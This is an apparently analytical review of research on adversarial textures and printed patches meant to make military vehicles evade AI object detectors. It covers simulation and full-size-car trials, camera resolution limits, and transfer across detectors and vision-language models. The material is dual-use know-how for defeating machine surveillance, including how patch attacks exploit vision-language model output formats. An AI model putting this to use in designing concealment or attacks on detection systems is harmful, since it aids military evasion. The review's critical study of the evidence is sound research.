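- **Painted area:** windows and some other parts left as they were, so that the car could still drive.
- **Colour:** a small number of colours, either chosen by the optimizer or fixed in advance. The fixed palette had five colours, drawn from the colours of the background photographs.

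Yeghiazaryan and colleagues optimized the textures against the detectors RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv5 together. They then tested the textures with the simple renderer used in the optimization and with Blender, which simulates light more realistically. The table gives the average fall in AP, in percentage points.

| Texture | Simple renderer | Blender |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 51.0 | 63.2 |
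| Large squares | 53.3 | 59.0 |
| Limited painted area | 32.7 | 40.7 |
| Few colours, chosen by the optimizer | 46.2 | 65.0 |
| Five fixed colours | 7.5 | 48.5 |
| Large squares, five fixed colours | 9.6 | 48.9 |
| All limits, with fixed colours | 2.5 | 38.3 |
| Random squares, same five colours | 0.6 | 17.8 |

Using large squares made the adversarial texture only slightly less effective, as did limiting the number of colours when the optimizer could choose them. Restricting the texture to the colours of the landscape, as conventional camouflage does, reduced its effectiveness much more. When its colours weren't restricted, the optimizer moved towards highly saturated ones, whatever texture it started from.

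The matched comparison is between optimized and random layouts of squares in the same five colours. In Blender, the optimized layout lowered AP by 48.9 points and the random one by 17.8. Optimization therefore added about 31 points, and more than a third of the total drop came from repainting the car in squares. In the simple renderer, optimization added only 9 points.

Much of the difference between the renderers probably comes from how the detectors were trained. They learned from the simple renderer's images and scored above 99% AP on ordinary cars in them. Two of the three were less reliable on Blender images, where even random squares reduced their accuracy. The Blender results therefore may not reliably predict how well the textures would work against a detector trained on images like those it has to search.

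Leaving parts of the car unpainted lowered the unrestricted texture's effect by about a third in both renderers. No random pattern was tested with the same parts unpainted, so it remains uncertain how much optimization adds to the most practical texture.

Yeghiazaryan and colleagues also changed the shape of the car. Bulges of up to 40% of its width lowered AP by 72.5 points in Blender without any new paint, more than the unrestricted texture did. Smaller bulges, up to 20% of the width, combined with optimized squares in the fixed colours, lowered it by 71.2 points. A net on poles changes a vehicle's apparent shape much more cheaply than rebuilding its bodywork, and it may already provide some of the benefit that a designer would seek from a texture.

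### Blending in and fooling the detector at once

In *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, another group from Carnegie Mellon and the Army Research Laboratory trained an image generator to repaint each vehicle in the colours and style of the area around it. They then trained it further to lower a detector's confidence, with a penalty for moving away from the colours of the first version. Comparing the two versions shows roughly what optimization adds to background matching. The table gives AP at an IoU of 0.5, on a scale of 0 to 100.

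| Photographs and detector | Original vehicle | Matched | Matched and optimized |
|---|---|---|---|
| General photographs, Faster R-CNN | 85.6 | 67.2 | 15.0 |
| General photographs, ViTDet | 91.4 | 73.6 | 19.2 |
| Aerial, Faster R-CNN | 98.3 | 92.4 | 18.3 |
| Aerial, ViTDet | 97.8 | 85.2 | 13.7 |

Background matching alone lowered AP by 6 to 18 points, and optimization lowered it by another 52 to 74. Matching was sometimes more effective when the software copied a typical feature of the scene, such as a house, a field or a tree, instead of the area beside the vehicle. With ViTDet, a transformer-based detector, copying a typical feature lowered AP on the aerial photographs to 52.9 without optimization and to 11.1 with it.

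These are the strongest results for combining a conventional principle with optimization, but they come from edited photographs, each with its own design. The comparison also covers only background matching by paint, without nets, branches or other covers. Simulated trucks and edited photographs don't show what happens on a real vehicle. Di, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested that with a full-size car in *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*

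### Would a texture still help with a net?

Schwegmann reasonably expects adversarial camouflage to supplement the classical kind, but the August 2026 article from Saab gives no measurements to support this. Saab describes printing adversarial patterns on nets and other products, and warns that mass-produced nets repeat their printed pattern, which could help AI recognize them. Because Saab sells nets, it would benefit if customers believed that nets remain necessary and that their existing ones need replacing.

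As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public trial of an adversarial print on or under a camouflage net. Stein and colleagues tested real nets, branches and multispectral covers, but no adversarial textures. Companies may have unpublished results. *3D Adversarial Camouflage*, a web page by a former researcher at the company Advai, describes a vehicle pattern that looks military and fools detectors, but a non-disclosure agreement covers the method and the test results.

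A calculation suggests how much of a hull texture's effect might remain under a net. Suppose a detector gives a bare vehicle a raw score of 2, which the sigmoid function converts to a confidence of 0.88, and a texture lowers the raw score by 3. If a net lets through a fifth of the pattern's contrast, a rough linear estimate puts the texture's reduction at only 0.6. The confidences below come from these invented figures.

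| Vehicle | Without texture | With texture |
|---|---|---|
| Bare | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Under a net that matches the background poorly | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Under a net that matches it well | 0.27 | 0.17 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the texture still prevents detection under the poor net, although most of its effect has gone. Under the good net it makes no difference, because the detector would miss the vehicle anyway. A weakened texture could therefore help in borderline cases, such as a net put up in a hurry or one in the wrong colours for the season.

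The real loss could be larger than this estimate. An optimized texture relies on the combined effect of thousands of colour changes, and a net hides many of them and breaks up the rest. The net's own colours and shadows also add patterns that the optimization did not account for.

A net could also make a texture more useful. In simulation, Phute and colleagues found that textures defeated detectors in all eight usable tests on traffic lights and eight of ten on buses, but only one of ten on pedestrians and none of ten on fire hydrants. They think detectors recognize pedestrians and hydrants largely by their outlines, which a texture does not change, although differences in how the software applied the textures also affected the results. A net that broke up a tank's outline might make a detector rely more on the surface that was still visible, but no experiment has tested this.

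Printing the pattern on the net would keep it in view. Manufacturers already print nets, and the Fraunhofer method could in principle work with their approved colours. But the methods for vehicles assume that each part of the texture stays at a known place on a rigid surface. A crew drapes a net differently each time and wind moves it afterwards, so folds hide some parts of the print and bring distant parts together.

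Existing results suggest that such changes matter. The large aircraft patch lost half its gain when Adhikari and colleagues used it at a smaller size, and the Fraunhofer patterns optimized as pasted patches had little effect on clothing. Designers of adversarial T-shirts have simulated moving, wrinkled cloth during optimization, according to *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams*. A net designer could try the same, but a loose net over a gun barrel and turret folds much more deeply than a shirt. A cover fitted tightly to the hull would avoid most of this movement, so it may suit an adversarial print better than a net.

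## What happens when the texture leaves the simulator?

One adversarial texture doubled a detector's miss rate in simulation. On a full-size car, it raised the miss rate by less than half as much, and it barely affected several other detectors. Some flaws in the experiment could have hidden part of the effect, and others could have created it. Most other physical tests have used toy-sized cars or flat patches.

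### A Peugeot in printed film

Di and colleagues, from the Xi'an Research Institute of High Technology in China, printed their texture on plastic film and wrapped a Peugeot 307 sedan in it. They chose a matte film because glare would hide parts of the pattern. They left the windows, wheels and headlights uncovered.

The texture came from earlier work on a different car. Software matched that car's bonnet, doors, roof and boot to the Peugeot's, then moved, rotated and scaled each piece of the pattern to fit and blended the seams. The original design was only detailed enough for a 1:24 scale model, so a neural network enlarged it and filled in fine detail.

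The researchers parked the car facing north, south, east and west. They photographed it from all sides at two distances, and from a rooftop about two storeys up. They then ran six detectors on the 394 pictures of the car with and without the wrap, using a confidence threshold of 0.25. The detectors had been trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and received no further training. The table gives percentages, with AP at an IoU of 0.5.

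| Detector | Miss rate, unwrapped | Miss rate, wrapped | AP, unwrapped | AP, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 3.87 | 17.00 | 98.80 | 94.06 |
| YOLOv8 | 4.66 | 10.50 | 98.67 | 95.93 |
| YOLO11 | 4.39 | 7.35 | 99.04 | 97.21 |
| RT-DETR | 0.00 | 2.50 | 99.50 | 98.43 |
| SSD | 14.10 | 12.70 | 99.50 | 98.50 |
| Faster R-CNN | 13.60 | 10.40 | 97.40 | 92.00 |

Even YOLOv5, which the wrap affected most, still found the car in 83% of the pictures. SSD and Faster R-CNN missed the wrapped car less often than the unwrapped one, although their AP fell. When the wrap worked, the detector either missed the car entirely or labelled it a vase, a skateboard or a suitcase. A wrong label would give a crew limited protection, because an analyst might well check a car-sized object labelled as a suitcase.

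Di and colleagues also tested the texture in simulation and on a scale model. Each cell below shows the miss rate without the texture, then with it.

| Setting | YOLOv5 | YOLOv8 | RT-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 28.78 → 59.50 | 29.20 → 63.20 | 13.09 → 63.27 |
| Scale model | 31.56 → 19.84 | 39.66 → 47.29 | 32.78 → 62.78 |
| Full-size car | 3.87 → 17.00 | 4.66 → 10.50 | 0.00 → 2.50 |

The reported loss of about 60% between simulation and the real car is for YOLOv5, the detector with the smallest loss. YOLOv8's rise shrank from 34 points in simulation to 6 on the real car, and RT-DETR's shrank from 50 points to 2.5.

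Cars were also much easier to detect in the real photographs. YOLOv5 missed 29% of the simulated cars in ordinary paint but only 4% of the real ones. When a detector's confidence is barely high enough to report a car, a small disturbance is enough to make it miss the car. In one of the failed attacks on the Peugeot, the confidence fell from 0.90 to 0.74, and the car was still detected. Part of the gap between simulation and reality may therefore come from clearer pictures rather than damage to the pattern.

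### Which faults could hide an effect, and which could create one?

Chance could explain several of the changes on the real car. If half of the 394 pictures show the wrapped car, YOLOv5's 13-point rise has a 95% margin of error of about 6 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. YOLOv8's 5.8-point rise barely exceeds its margin of about 5. The changes for YOLO11, SSD and Faster R-CNN are well within their margins, and RT-DETR's 2.5% would amount to about five pictures. The true margins are wider, because neighbouring views of one parked car are not independent samples.

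The lack of a control wrap is the most serious flaw that could produce a spurious effect. *Vehicle robust adversarial texture generation based on data augmentation* (Cai, Di and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the texture, did compare it with random noise in simulation. YOLOv5's precision was 75.4% with no attack, 62.5% with noise and 36.2% with the texture, so noise alone lowered precision by a third as much as the texture did. If the same share applied to the Peugeot, about 4 of the 13 points would come from the unusual appearance and 9 from optimization. This estimate is rough because precision and miss rate count different errors.

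Printing and fitting the film took about a week, and the light and camera positions changed in the meantime. Di and colleagues mention this gap as one possible reason why SSD and Faster R-CNN had lower miss rates on the wrapped car. But changes that can lower a miss rate by three points could also explain the increases for YOLO11 and RT-DETR, which were about as large.

Other flaws in the test probably made the texture look less effective than it could be. Adapting it to another car stretched and cropped the pattern, and enlarging it may have distorted the details. The designers had optimized it against YOLOv3, which was not among the six detectors tested. The test also used a low confidence threshold, so a texture that cut a detector's confidence from 0.9 to 0.3 would not have raised the miss rate.

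The wrap probably made the car harder for YOLOv5 to find, and a texture made for the Peugeot and the detector in use might have done considerably better. For most of the other detectors, the figures give little evidence that the wrap affected the miss rate.

### Evening light and the view from above

Di and colleagues took another 200 pictures of the wrapped car between late afternoon and twilight. YOLOv5 missed the car in 7.6% of them, less than half its daytime rate. Faster R-CNN missed it in 0.5% and SSD in none. The researchers conclude that weak light keeps the camera from recording the pattern's fine detail, so the detectors rely more on the outline, wheels and windows.

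However, the evening pictures didn't include the unwrapped car. Faster R-CNN and SSD had each missed the *unwrapped* car in about 14% of the daytime pictures, so the evening pictures must have been easier for these two detectors for some reason unrelated to the texture. The same reason could explain YOLOv5's improvement.

Indoor experiments also cast some doubt on the explanation. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) put a printed patch among household objects, fixed a webcam's exposure and varied the lamp's brightness. Dimming the lamp made little difference. When the picture became too bright, the patch stopped working because pale areas reached the sensor's maximum value and the differences between them disappeared. Harsh sun on a pale pattern may therefore be a greater problem than dusk. But a camera that adjusts to dim light adds noise or blur, so Di and colleagues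 could still be right about the evening.

A digital test of coloured lighting made the patch look much more effective than it was. With the patch in view, the detector's mAP was 0.40 under a real coloured lamp, but 0.14 when Schack and colleagues imitated the same lighting in software as closely as they could.

Di and colleagues report no miss rate for their 26 drone images of the wrapped Peugeot and no comparison with the unwrapped car. In examples from these images, YOLOv5 labelled the car a snowboard, Faster R-CNN called it a bottle, and YOLOv9 and DETR both called it a cell phone. Di and colleagues suggest that this happens because the view from above shows mostly patterned roof and hides the wheels and grille.

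An ordinary car can produce the same mistake. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) found in *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* that a detector common in this research always labelled their simulated car a "cell phone" from directly above. Its accuracy fell rapidly once the camera was more than 45 degrees above the horizontal, because everyday photographs rarely show cars from such angles. The drone result may therefore be due more to the detectors' training than to the wrap. An army that searches from drones would presumably train its detector on overhead pictures.

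### Why results on scale models look better

Liu, Yan and colleagues designed their method, PAV-Camou, for real cars and report far better physical results than Di and colleagues did. But their physical tests used a 3D-printed Chevrolet Impala at 1:20 scale.

They rendered the patterned panels with a differentiable renderer and everything else with CARLA's more realistic one. They also adjusted the UV map so that the pattern could be printed flat and stuck on curved panels with little stretching. They put the model car on a turntable and filmed a full turn with a phone, first level with the car and then from 20 degrees above it. The control was a pattern of coarse random squares in the same places. The "natural" version has an extra constraint to make the pattern look less artificial. The table gives the percentage of frames in which each detector found the car.

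| Detector | Original paint | Random pattern | PAV-Camou | Natural version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 81.8 | 81.8 | 9.1 | 64.8 |
| YOLOv3 | 62.5 | 44.3 | 1.1 | 28.4 |
| SSD | 84.1 | 95.5 | 70.5 | 84.1 |
| DETR | 80.7 | 69.3 | 20.5 | 54.5 |
| DINO | 58.0 | 45.5 | 12.5 | 45.5 |
| DDQ | 78.4 | 70.5 | 14.8 | 53.4 |

The texture beat the random pattern by 25 to 73 percentage points, although Liu, Yan and colleagues had optimized it only against Faster R-CNN. This is good evidence that an optimized texture can keep its advantage after it is printed and photographed. All the percentages are multiples of 1/88, which suggests that each is based on about 88 frames, but the differences are too large for the small sample to matter much.

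The natural version is closer to what an army might accept, but it did much worse. In simulation it had succeeded against Faster R-CNN in 77% of cases, compared with 90% for the unrestricted texture. On the model car, Faster R-CNN detected it in 65% of frames, and DINO detected it exactly as often as it detected the random pattern.

Small errors of fit also made the camouflage much less effective. Without the adjusted UV map, the printed pattern had distortions that a person would hardly notice, yet Faster R-CNN's detection rate rose from 9.1% to 45.5%. YOLOv3's rose from 1.1% to 79.5%, higher than with the original paint. Leaving out the realistic renderer had a similar effect. If such slight distortions matter, the stretching and cropping needed to fit another car's texture to the Peugeot may have removed much of that texture's effect.

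The small size of the scale models may also have helped the textures work. Without an added texture, DINO missed the toy Impala in 42% of frames, and Di and colleagues' three detectors missed their scale model in 32% to 40% of pictures. The same three detectors missed the unwrapped Peugeot in less than 5%. A toy car on a turntable probably looks less like the cars in COCO, so the detector's confidence score is already lower before a texture is added.

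Results on the scale model were also a poor guide to the real car. With RT-DETR, the texture nearly doubled the miss rate on the model but added only 2.5 points on the Peugeot. With YOLOv5, the texture lowered the miss rate on the model from 31.56% to 19.84%, while precision dropped from 97.40% to 45.13%. The pattern may have made YOLOv5 draw many extra boxes, most wrong but some on the car, or the table may contain a mistake. Either way, it is hard to accept Di and colleagues' description of the model results as intermediate between simulation and reality, at least for this detector.

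Scale models remain common because full-size wraps are expensive and slow to make. Liu and colleagues used a 1:18 model in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, and *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used 1:24 model Audis. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* placed a 3D-printed sedan in front of projected photographs, and treated AP as unreliable because it had so few pictures.

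### Printed patches on real cars

Flat patches have sometimes worked well on full-size vehicles. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) laid printed sheets of 119 by 84 centimetres on the roofs of three real cars. They filmed the cars from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up, and from a drone at 60 metres. The detector was a YOLOv3 they had trained on overhead images, so it lacked the weakness that complicates the Peugeot's drone pictures.

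The roof patches lowered the average objectness score by 25% to 80%, depending on the car and the conditions. For a white car in the sun, the score fell by 71% in a side street but only 25% in a car park. The test setup favoured the patches, because Du and colleagues had full access to the detector and had optimized each patch on pictures of its test site, taken from the same height as in the test.

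A random patch, tested only in edited pictures, reduced the score by 29% in the street and 51% in the car park, compared with 71% and 88% for the optimized patches. Some of the outdoor effect could therefore come from putting any large printed sheet on a vehicle's roof.

Strips of pattern on the ground around the car worked better than roof patches in edited pictures but worse outdoors. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, suggest that small placement errors and changes of viewpoint make the strips less effective, while a roof patch moves with the car. Woo and Lee take their physical results from Du and colleagues, so both papers rely on the same field trial. In Woo and Lee's own digital test, mAP was 56.2% without a patch, 20.0% with a random roof patch and 6.0% with an optimized one, so the random patch achieved 36 points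 of the optimized patch's 50-point reduction.

A newer trial, reported in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026), found no effect outdoors from printed decals that fit on a single flat panel. Because the trial was small, it showed only that the success rate was probably no higher than 13.3%. The simulation had predicted 12.1%, so the simulated effect could have carried over fully or not at all.

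Even in simulation, applying any object of the same size would have produced most of the decals' apparent success against detectors. After Shrestha and colleagues subtracted the effect of a control decal, the remaining gain was at most 2.6 percentage points on each of the four detectors. The decals did better against some segmentation networks, which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes.

Limiting a pattern to printable colours does not always weaken it. Shrestha and colleagues also printed and scanned a chart of 216 colour patches, then allowed the optimizer to use only colours that the printer could reproduce. This made the decals more effective against three of the six standard segmentation networks and less effective against two of the four detectors.

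The choice of hues mattered more. Among palettes with the same number of colours and equal lightness and saturation, the margin over the control's success rate ranged from 3.5% to 13.6%. An army could not assume that the optimizer would work equally well with two equally dull camouflage palettes.

### What a camera can resolve at one kilometre

Distance limits a texture however well somebody prints it. If a camera has a horizontal field of view *θ* and *N* pixels across, each pixel at distance *d* covers a width of

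*g* = 2*d* tan(*θ*/2) / *N*.

At a distance of one kilometre, a camera with a 20-degree field of view captures a scene about 353 metres wide. If the image is 1,920 pixels wide, each pixel covers about 18 centimetres, and a truck 7 metres long spans about 38 pixels. It takes at least two pixels to record one light and one dark patch, so a pattern that repeats more often than about every 37 centimetres either disappears or shows up only as a false, coarser pattern.

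| Field of view | Distance | Width of one pixel | Length of a 7 m truck | Finest visible repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | 100 m | 1.8 cm | 381 pixels | 3.7 cm |
| 20° | 500 m | 9.2 cm | 76 pixels | 18 cm |
| 20° | 1,000 m | 18 cm | 38 pixels | 37 cm |
| 2° | 1,000 m | 1.8 cm | 385 pixels | 3.6 cm |

These are best cases, since haze, vibration and an imperfect lens remove further detail. The software may remove even more, because many detectors shrink a picture to 640 pixels across before searching it. That would reduce the truck to about 13 pixels and raise the finest visible repeat to 1.1 metres. Cutting the picture into tiles avoids this but takes more computing time.

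Zooming in restores the detail, as the last row shows, but narrows the camera's view to a strip 35 metres wide. An operator would normally zoom in after something had drawn attention to the spot. A fine texture might then stop the detector from confirming the find, but it would not have helped the truck escape notice before that.

Designers can account for the camera's limited resolution during optimization. Shrestha and colleagues worked with 5.6 centimetres of ground per pixel. A decal 2 metres wide spans 36 pixels, but its design is 256 points wide, or about seven points across each pixel. They therefore blur the design before every test so that the optimizer can't rely on detail the camera cannot record.

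A coarse pattern gives the optimizer fewer choices. From the side, a truck 3 metres high covers about 60,000 pixels at 100 metres but only about 600 in the one-kilometre picture. At one kilometre, each of the 15-centimetre squares that Yeghiazaryan and colleagues considered practical for a crew to paint would be smaller than a pixel. To stay visible at that range, the patches would have to be nearly as large as those of ordinary disruptive paint.

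## Does the texture survive a change of detector?

An adversarial texture usually keeps some of its effect on a detector its designers did not use, but how much varies widely. A texture that does better in the white-box test can do worse against another detector. Dimitriu and colleagues tested textures on a simulated army truck. Their own texture cut YOLOv8's detection rate to 1.0%, while a version of the older DTA texture, re-optimized for the truck, cut it only to 29.1%. But FCOS, which they had not optimized against, found the truck in 55.1% of pictures with their texture and 38.5% with the DTA texture.

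### Why a pattern transfers at all

Detectors trained on similar photographs learn many of the same cues, such as wheels and windows, so a pattern that disrupts those cues can affect several detectors. Bayer, Münch and colleagues (2024), in *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection*, cite an earlier experiment in which attacks transferred better the more the detectors' training pictures overlapped. In their own tests, a plain mid-grey square lowered the scores of all 28 detectors. They suspect this is because training software commonly fills gaps and margins with the same grey.

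Differences in architecture can prevent transfer even between detectors trained on the same data. *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (2020) describes patches for a car that were optimized against YOLOv2 and tested on other detectors also trained on COCO. The patches succeeded in only 10.5% to 13.8% of cases against YOLOv3 and did not transfer to two R-CNN-type detectors.

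Whether two detectors share a type of architecture does not reliably predict how well a texture will transfer between them. Liu and colleagues found that a texture optimized on Swin-T, a transformer, transferred better to convolutional networks than one optimized on YOLOv3, which is convolutional. Swin-T's gradients were more similar to those of the other networks than YOLOv3's were.

Two detectors may also receive the same picture at different resolutions. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, shrank pictures to 640 pixels across for ordinary detectors and 448 for vision-language models. With the 20-degree lens described earlier, the finest pattern visible at one kilometre repeats every 1.1 metres at 640 pixels and every 1.6 metres at 448. A pattern that repeats every 1.3 metres could therefore affect the first detector but be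 invisible to the second.

Whether a texture transfers also depends on the detectors' class lists. COCO has classes for cars, trucks and buses but none for tanks. A texture that only lowers the "truck" score may have no effect on a military detector's "tank" score.

For a small change of texture, the gradient similarity introduced earlier measures transfer directly. Suppose the designer moves the texture by a small step *η* in the direction that best lowers the surrogate's score. The unknown detector's score then falls by

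*η* ‖*g*₂‖ *s*,

where *g*₂ is the unknown detector's gradient and *s* is its similarity to the surrogate's gradient. The best step against the unknown detector itself would lower its score by *η* ‖*g*₂‖, so *s* is the share of the possible effect that transfers. A similarity of 0.2 means that a fifth of it does. A finished texture is the result of thousands of steps, during which the gradients change, so this is only a rough guide.

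### Optimizing against several detectors

The same arithmetic explains why designers use several surrogates and what they lose by doing so. The table below uses invented similarities. The unknown detector's gradient has a similarity of 0.2 to each surrogate's, and the designer scales the surrogates' gradients to equal length and follows their sum. Each percentage gives the step's effect on a detector as a share of the effect that a step designed for that detector alone would have.

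| Surrogates | Effect on each surrogate | Effect on the unknown detector |
|---|---|---|
| One | 100% | 20% |
| Two nearly alike (similarity 0.9) | 97% | 21% |
| Two unrelated (similarity 0) | 71% | 28% |
| Four unrelated | 50% | 40% |

Liu and colleagues' experiments fit this pattern. Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, which are close relatives, worked far worse together as surrogates than combinations of dissimilar networks did. Results improved as the number of surrogates rose from two to four, but a fifth added little because the first four already covered most of its gradients.

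Dissimilar surrogates also conflict more. If darkening part of a door lowers one detector's score and raises another's by the same amount, the gradients cancel and the optimizer leaves that part unchanged. Liu and colleagues' software therefore divides the texture into small squares. In each square, it adjusts the surrogates' gradients until they are at right angles and equally long, then adds them, giving more weight to the detectors that still find the car. Working square by square instead of on the whole texture at once raised the success rate against unseen convolutional networks from 71% to 82%, but lengthened each step from 1.27 to 1.89 seconds.

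They also penalized strong responses in the detectors' internal layers. Without this penalty, success fell from 82% to 69% against unseen convolutional networks and from 80% to 65% against unseen transformers. The drop supports the idea that transfer depends partly on features the networks share.

The transfer results may be somewhat too favourable, because the surrogates were chosen by comparing the gradients of every detector in a pool, including those later used as the "unknown" detectors. An army could not compute the gradients of the enemy's detector before choosing its surrogates.

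Using several surrogates is not always best. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019) tested patches worn by people and found that those optimized against several detectors did better than those optimized against Faster R-CNN but worse than those optimized against YOLO. Bayer and colleagues found that larger networks usually make better surrogates than smaller ones of the same type. They also found that patches optimized on most other architectures worked better against YOLO-NAS than patches optimized on YOLO-NAS itself, so a white-box result is not always the best a pattern can achieve.

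Better optimization against a single surrogate can also improve transfer. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* optimized its texture against YOLOv3 alone. Its method copies each gradient to nearby texture points that the camera did not sample, and it removes conflicts between viewing angles. Together these changes lowered AP on the textured car from 12 to 2 for YOLOv3 and from 41 to 15 for Faster R-CNN, which was not used in the optimization. Some of the poor transfer of older textures may therefore be due to weak optimization more than to overfitting to one detector.

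### One texture for many vehicles

In *ACTIVE*, Suryanto, Kim and colleagues (2023) tried to make a texture that would work on any vehicle. Because a UV map is specific to one 3D model, they instead used triplanar mapping, which projects a repeated tile onto the vehicle from three directions, roughly from the side, the front and above. Each part of the surface receives the projection that it faces most directly. They optimized one tile on five simulated cars, shifting and rescaling it at random so that it would not depend on exact placement. Since the same tile repeats across the whole vehicle, the optimizer cannot design one pattern for the doors and another for the roof.

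The attack suppressed every class the detector could predict, not only "car". It applied DTA's logarithmic loss to the highest confidence for any class among boxes that overlapped the car enough. On YOLOv3, this gave an AP of 22.5, slightly below the 24.7 from DTA's older objective, so suppressing all classes did not weaken the attack there.

But the overlap rule can miss small boxes. Dimitriu and colleagues found that a similar rule excluded small boxes in the middle of their truck, and the detector then labeled parts of the truck's surface as apples or suitcases. So their own rule measured how much of each *box* lay on the truck.

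Suryanto and colleagues optimized the tile with YOLOv3 as the surrogate, then tested it on five cars, in scenes and on detectors not used in the optimization. The table gives AP for cars at an IoU of 0.5, on a scale of 0 to 100. Deformable DETR and PVT are based on transformers.

| Detector | Ordinary paint | Random pattern | Simple camouflage | ACTIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (surrogate) | 86.0 | 66.9 | 60.7 | 22.6 |
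| YOLOv7 | 92.5 | 85.7 | 69.6 | 41.6 |
| Dynamic R-CNN | 83.2 | 69.6 | 55.7 | 30.4 |
| Sparse R-CNN | 82.6 | 70.4 | 64.1 | 42.0 |
| Deformable DETR | 83.8 | 47.8 | 49.9 | 14.7 |
| PVT | 88.6 | 78.4 | 67.5 | 51.5 |

ACTIVE lowered AP more than the simple camouflage did on every detector, by an extra 38 points on the surrogate and 16 to 35 on the others. On PVT, AP fell by 37 points with ACTIVE and by 21 with the simple camouflage. Either control may have differed from ACTIVE in colours and patch sizes, so these gains may not be due to optimization alone.

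Changing the car made much less difference than changing the detector. YOLOv3's AP was 19.5 on one of the cars used in the optimization and 22.6 on the new cars. Suryanto and colleagues also put the tile on a simulated truck and a bus, where it lowered AP more than the competing textures. In a physical test with no control pattern, they wrapped the tile around a 1:10 model of a Tesla, and AP fell from 91 to 9 with YOLOv3 but only from 95 to 49 with YOLOv7.

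An extra constraint can push the tile towards the main colours of the background. Adding it to the smoothness penalty raised YOLOv3's AP from 20.2 to 28.2.

Newer methods have overtaken ACTIVE. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* compared it with later textures on six detectors, and AP was between 31 and 50 with ACTIVE and between 2 and 28 with the paper's new method. Both methods again used YOLOv3 as the surrogate. The new method's AP was 6 on DETR but 28 on PVT, and both are transformer-based, so knowing that an enemy's detector uses a transformer would not be enough to predict the result.

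### Black-box results from edited photographs

The image-editing method in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, from March 2026, transferred well in digital tests. The researchers trained their generator against either Faster R-CNN or ViTDet, then tested other models on the edited pictures. The aerial photographs came from LINZ, a collection of New Zealand images, and the general ones from COCO. The table gives AP at an IoU of 0.5 for the detectors. The last column gives the percentage of pictures in which vision-language models correctly stated whether a vehicle was present. White-box results are in italics.

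| Photographs | Detector attacked | Faster R-CNN | ViTDet | YOLOv5 | YOLOv8 | Vision and language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LINZ | None | 98.3 | 97.8 | 97.4 | 95.4 | 96.3 |
| LINZ | Faster R-CNN | *22.9* | 33.7 | 32.3 | 19.3 | 10.7 |
| LINZ | ViTDet | 11.4 | *12.4* | 38.6 | 25.2 | 11.3 |
| COCO | None | 85.6 | 91.4 | 88.3 | 90.7 | 87.5 |
| COCO | Faster R-CNN | *15.8* | 40.0 | 30.2 | 39.0 | 31.8 |
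| COCO | ViTDet | 38.5 | *15.9* | 34.4 | 39.6 | 33.0 |

The smallest black-box drop for any detector was 47.1 points, for Faster R-CNN on the COCO photographs. On the aerial photographs, edits meant to defeat ViTDet worked better against Faster R-CNN than edits meant to defeat Faster R-CNN itself.

It is unclear how much of this transfer comes from optimization. Matching a vehicle to the scene lowered AP even without optimization, and the black-box comparison doesn't include images that use matching alone. Blending a car into a field could affect all the detectors for the same reason ordinary camouflage works.

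The researchers acknowledge that the method has no model of 3D geometry, so an army also could not paint the result on a vehicle. The method uses the brightness of the original photograph as a rough substitute for shading, and software cannot separate dark paint from shadow in a single photograph. Detection confidence also fell in their physical test with 3D-printed models, but that test targeted Faster R-CNN, so all the black-box figures come from digital tests.

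### Detectors that take a text prompt

An open-vocabulary detector searches for whatever object a user names. A vision-language model can also answer questions about a picture or write out an object's coordinates. An opponent could use either to search for "tank" without a detector built for that class.

Liang and colleagues optimized a separate patch against each of 11 models and pasted each one digitally onto a person's torso. They counted only pictures in which the model still found the person behind a plain grey patch of the same size, which removes the effect of covering part of the body. The table covers nine of the models and gives the percentage of those pictures in which the optimized patch made the model fail.

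| Model | Type | All failures | No box at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | Fixed classes | 78.3 | 72.8 |
| RT-DETRv2 | Fixed classes | 61.9 | 53.5 |
| GroundingDINO Tiny | Open vocabulary | 63.6 | 49.4 |
| GroundingDINO Base | Open vocabulary | 54.9 | 29.9 |
| YOLO-World | Open vocabulary | 18.2 | 15.6 |
| InternVL3-2B | Vision-language | 57.7 | 56.7 |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | Vision-language | 55.2 | 53.4 |
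| Qwen3-VL-2B | Vision-language | 20.1 | 0.0 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | Vision-language | 9.2 | 0.7 |

The newer kinds of model are also vulnerable, though some are much less so than others. InternVL3 and PaliGemma produce a special marker before the coordinates, and a patch that suppresses the marker removes the box. Qwen3-VL and MiniCPM-V write coordinates as ordinary text, so the patch mostly just moves the box. Liang and colleagues consider a misplaced box more dangerous than a missing one, because a robot or car may act on it. But a missing box hides a vehicle better, because a misplaced one could still lead an analyst to the right field.

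The type of picture also matters. With the same patches on street scenes from self-driving cars, GroundingDINO Base still failed in 40.2% of cases but produced no box in only 1.4%.

Rewording the prompt can change the result as much as switching networks. InternVL3's failure rate dropped from 57.7% to 28.0% when the researchers rephrased the prompt, while MiniCPM-V's rose from 9.2% to 42.7% with another phrasing. A designer who had the exact model would still need to guess the operator's prompt.

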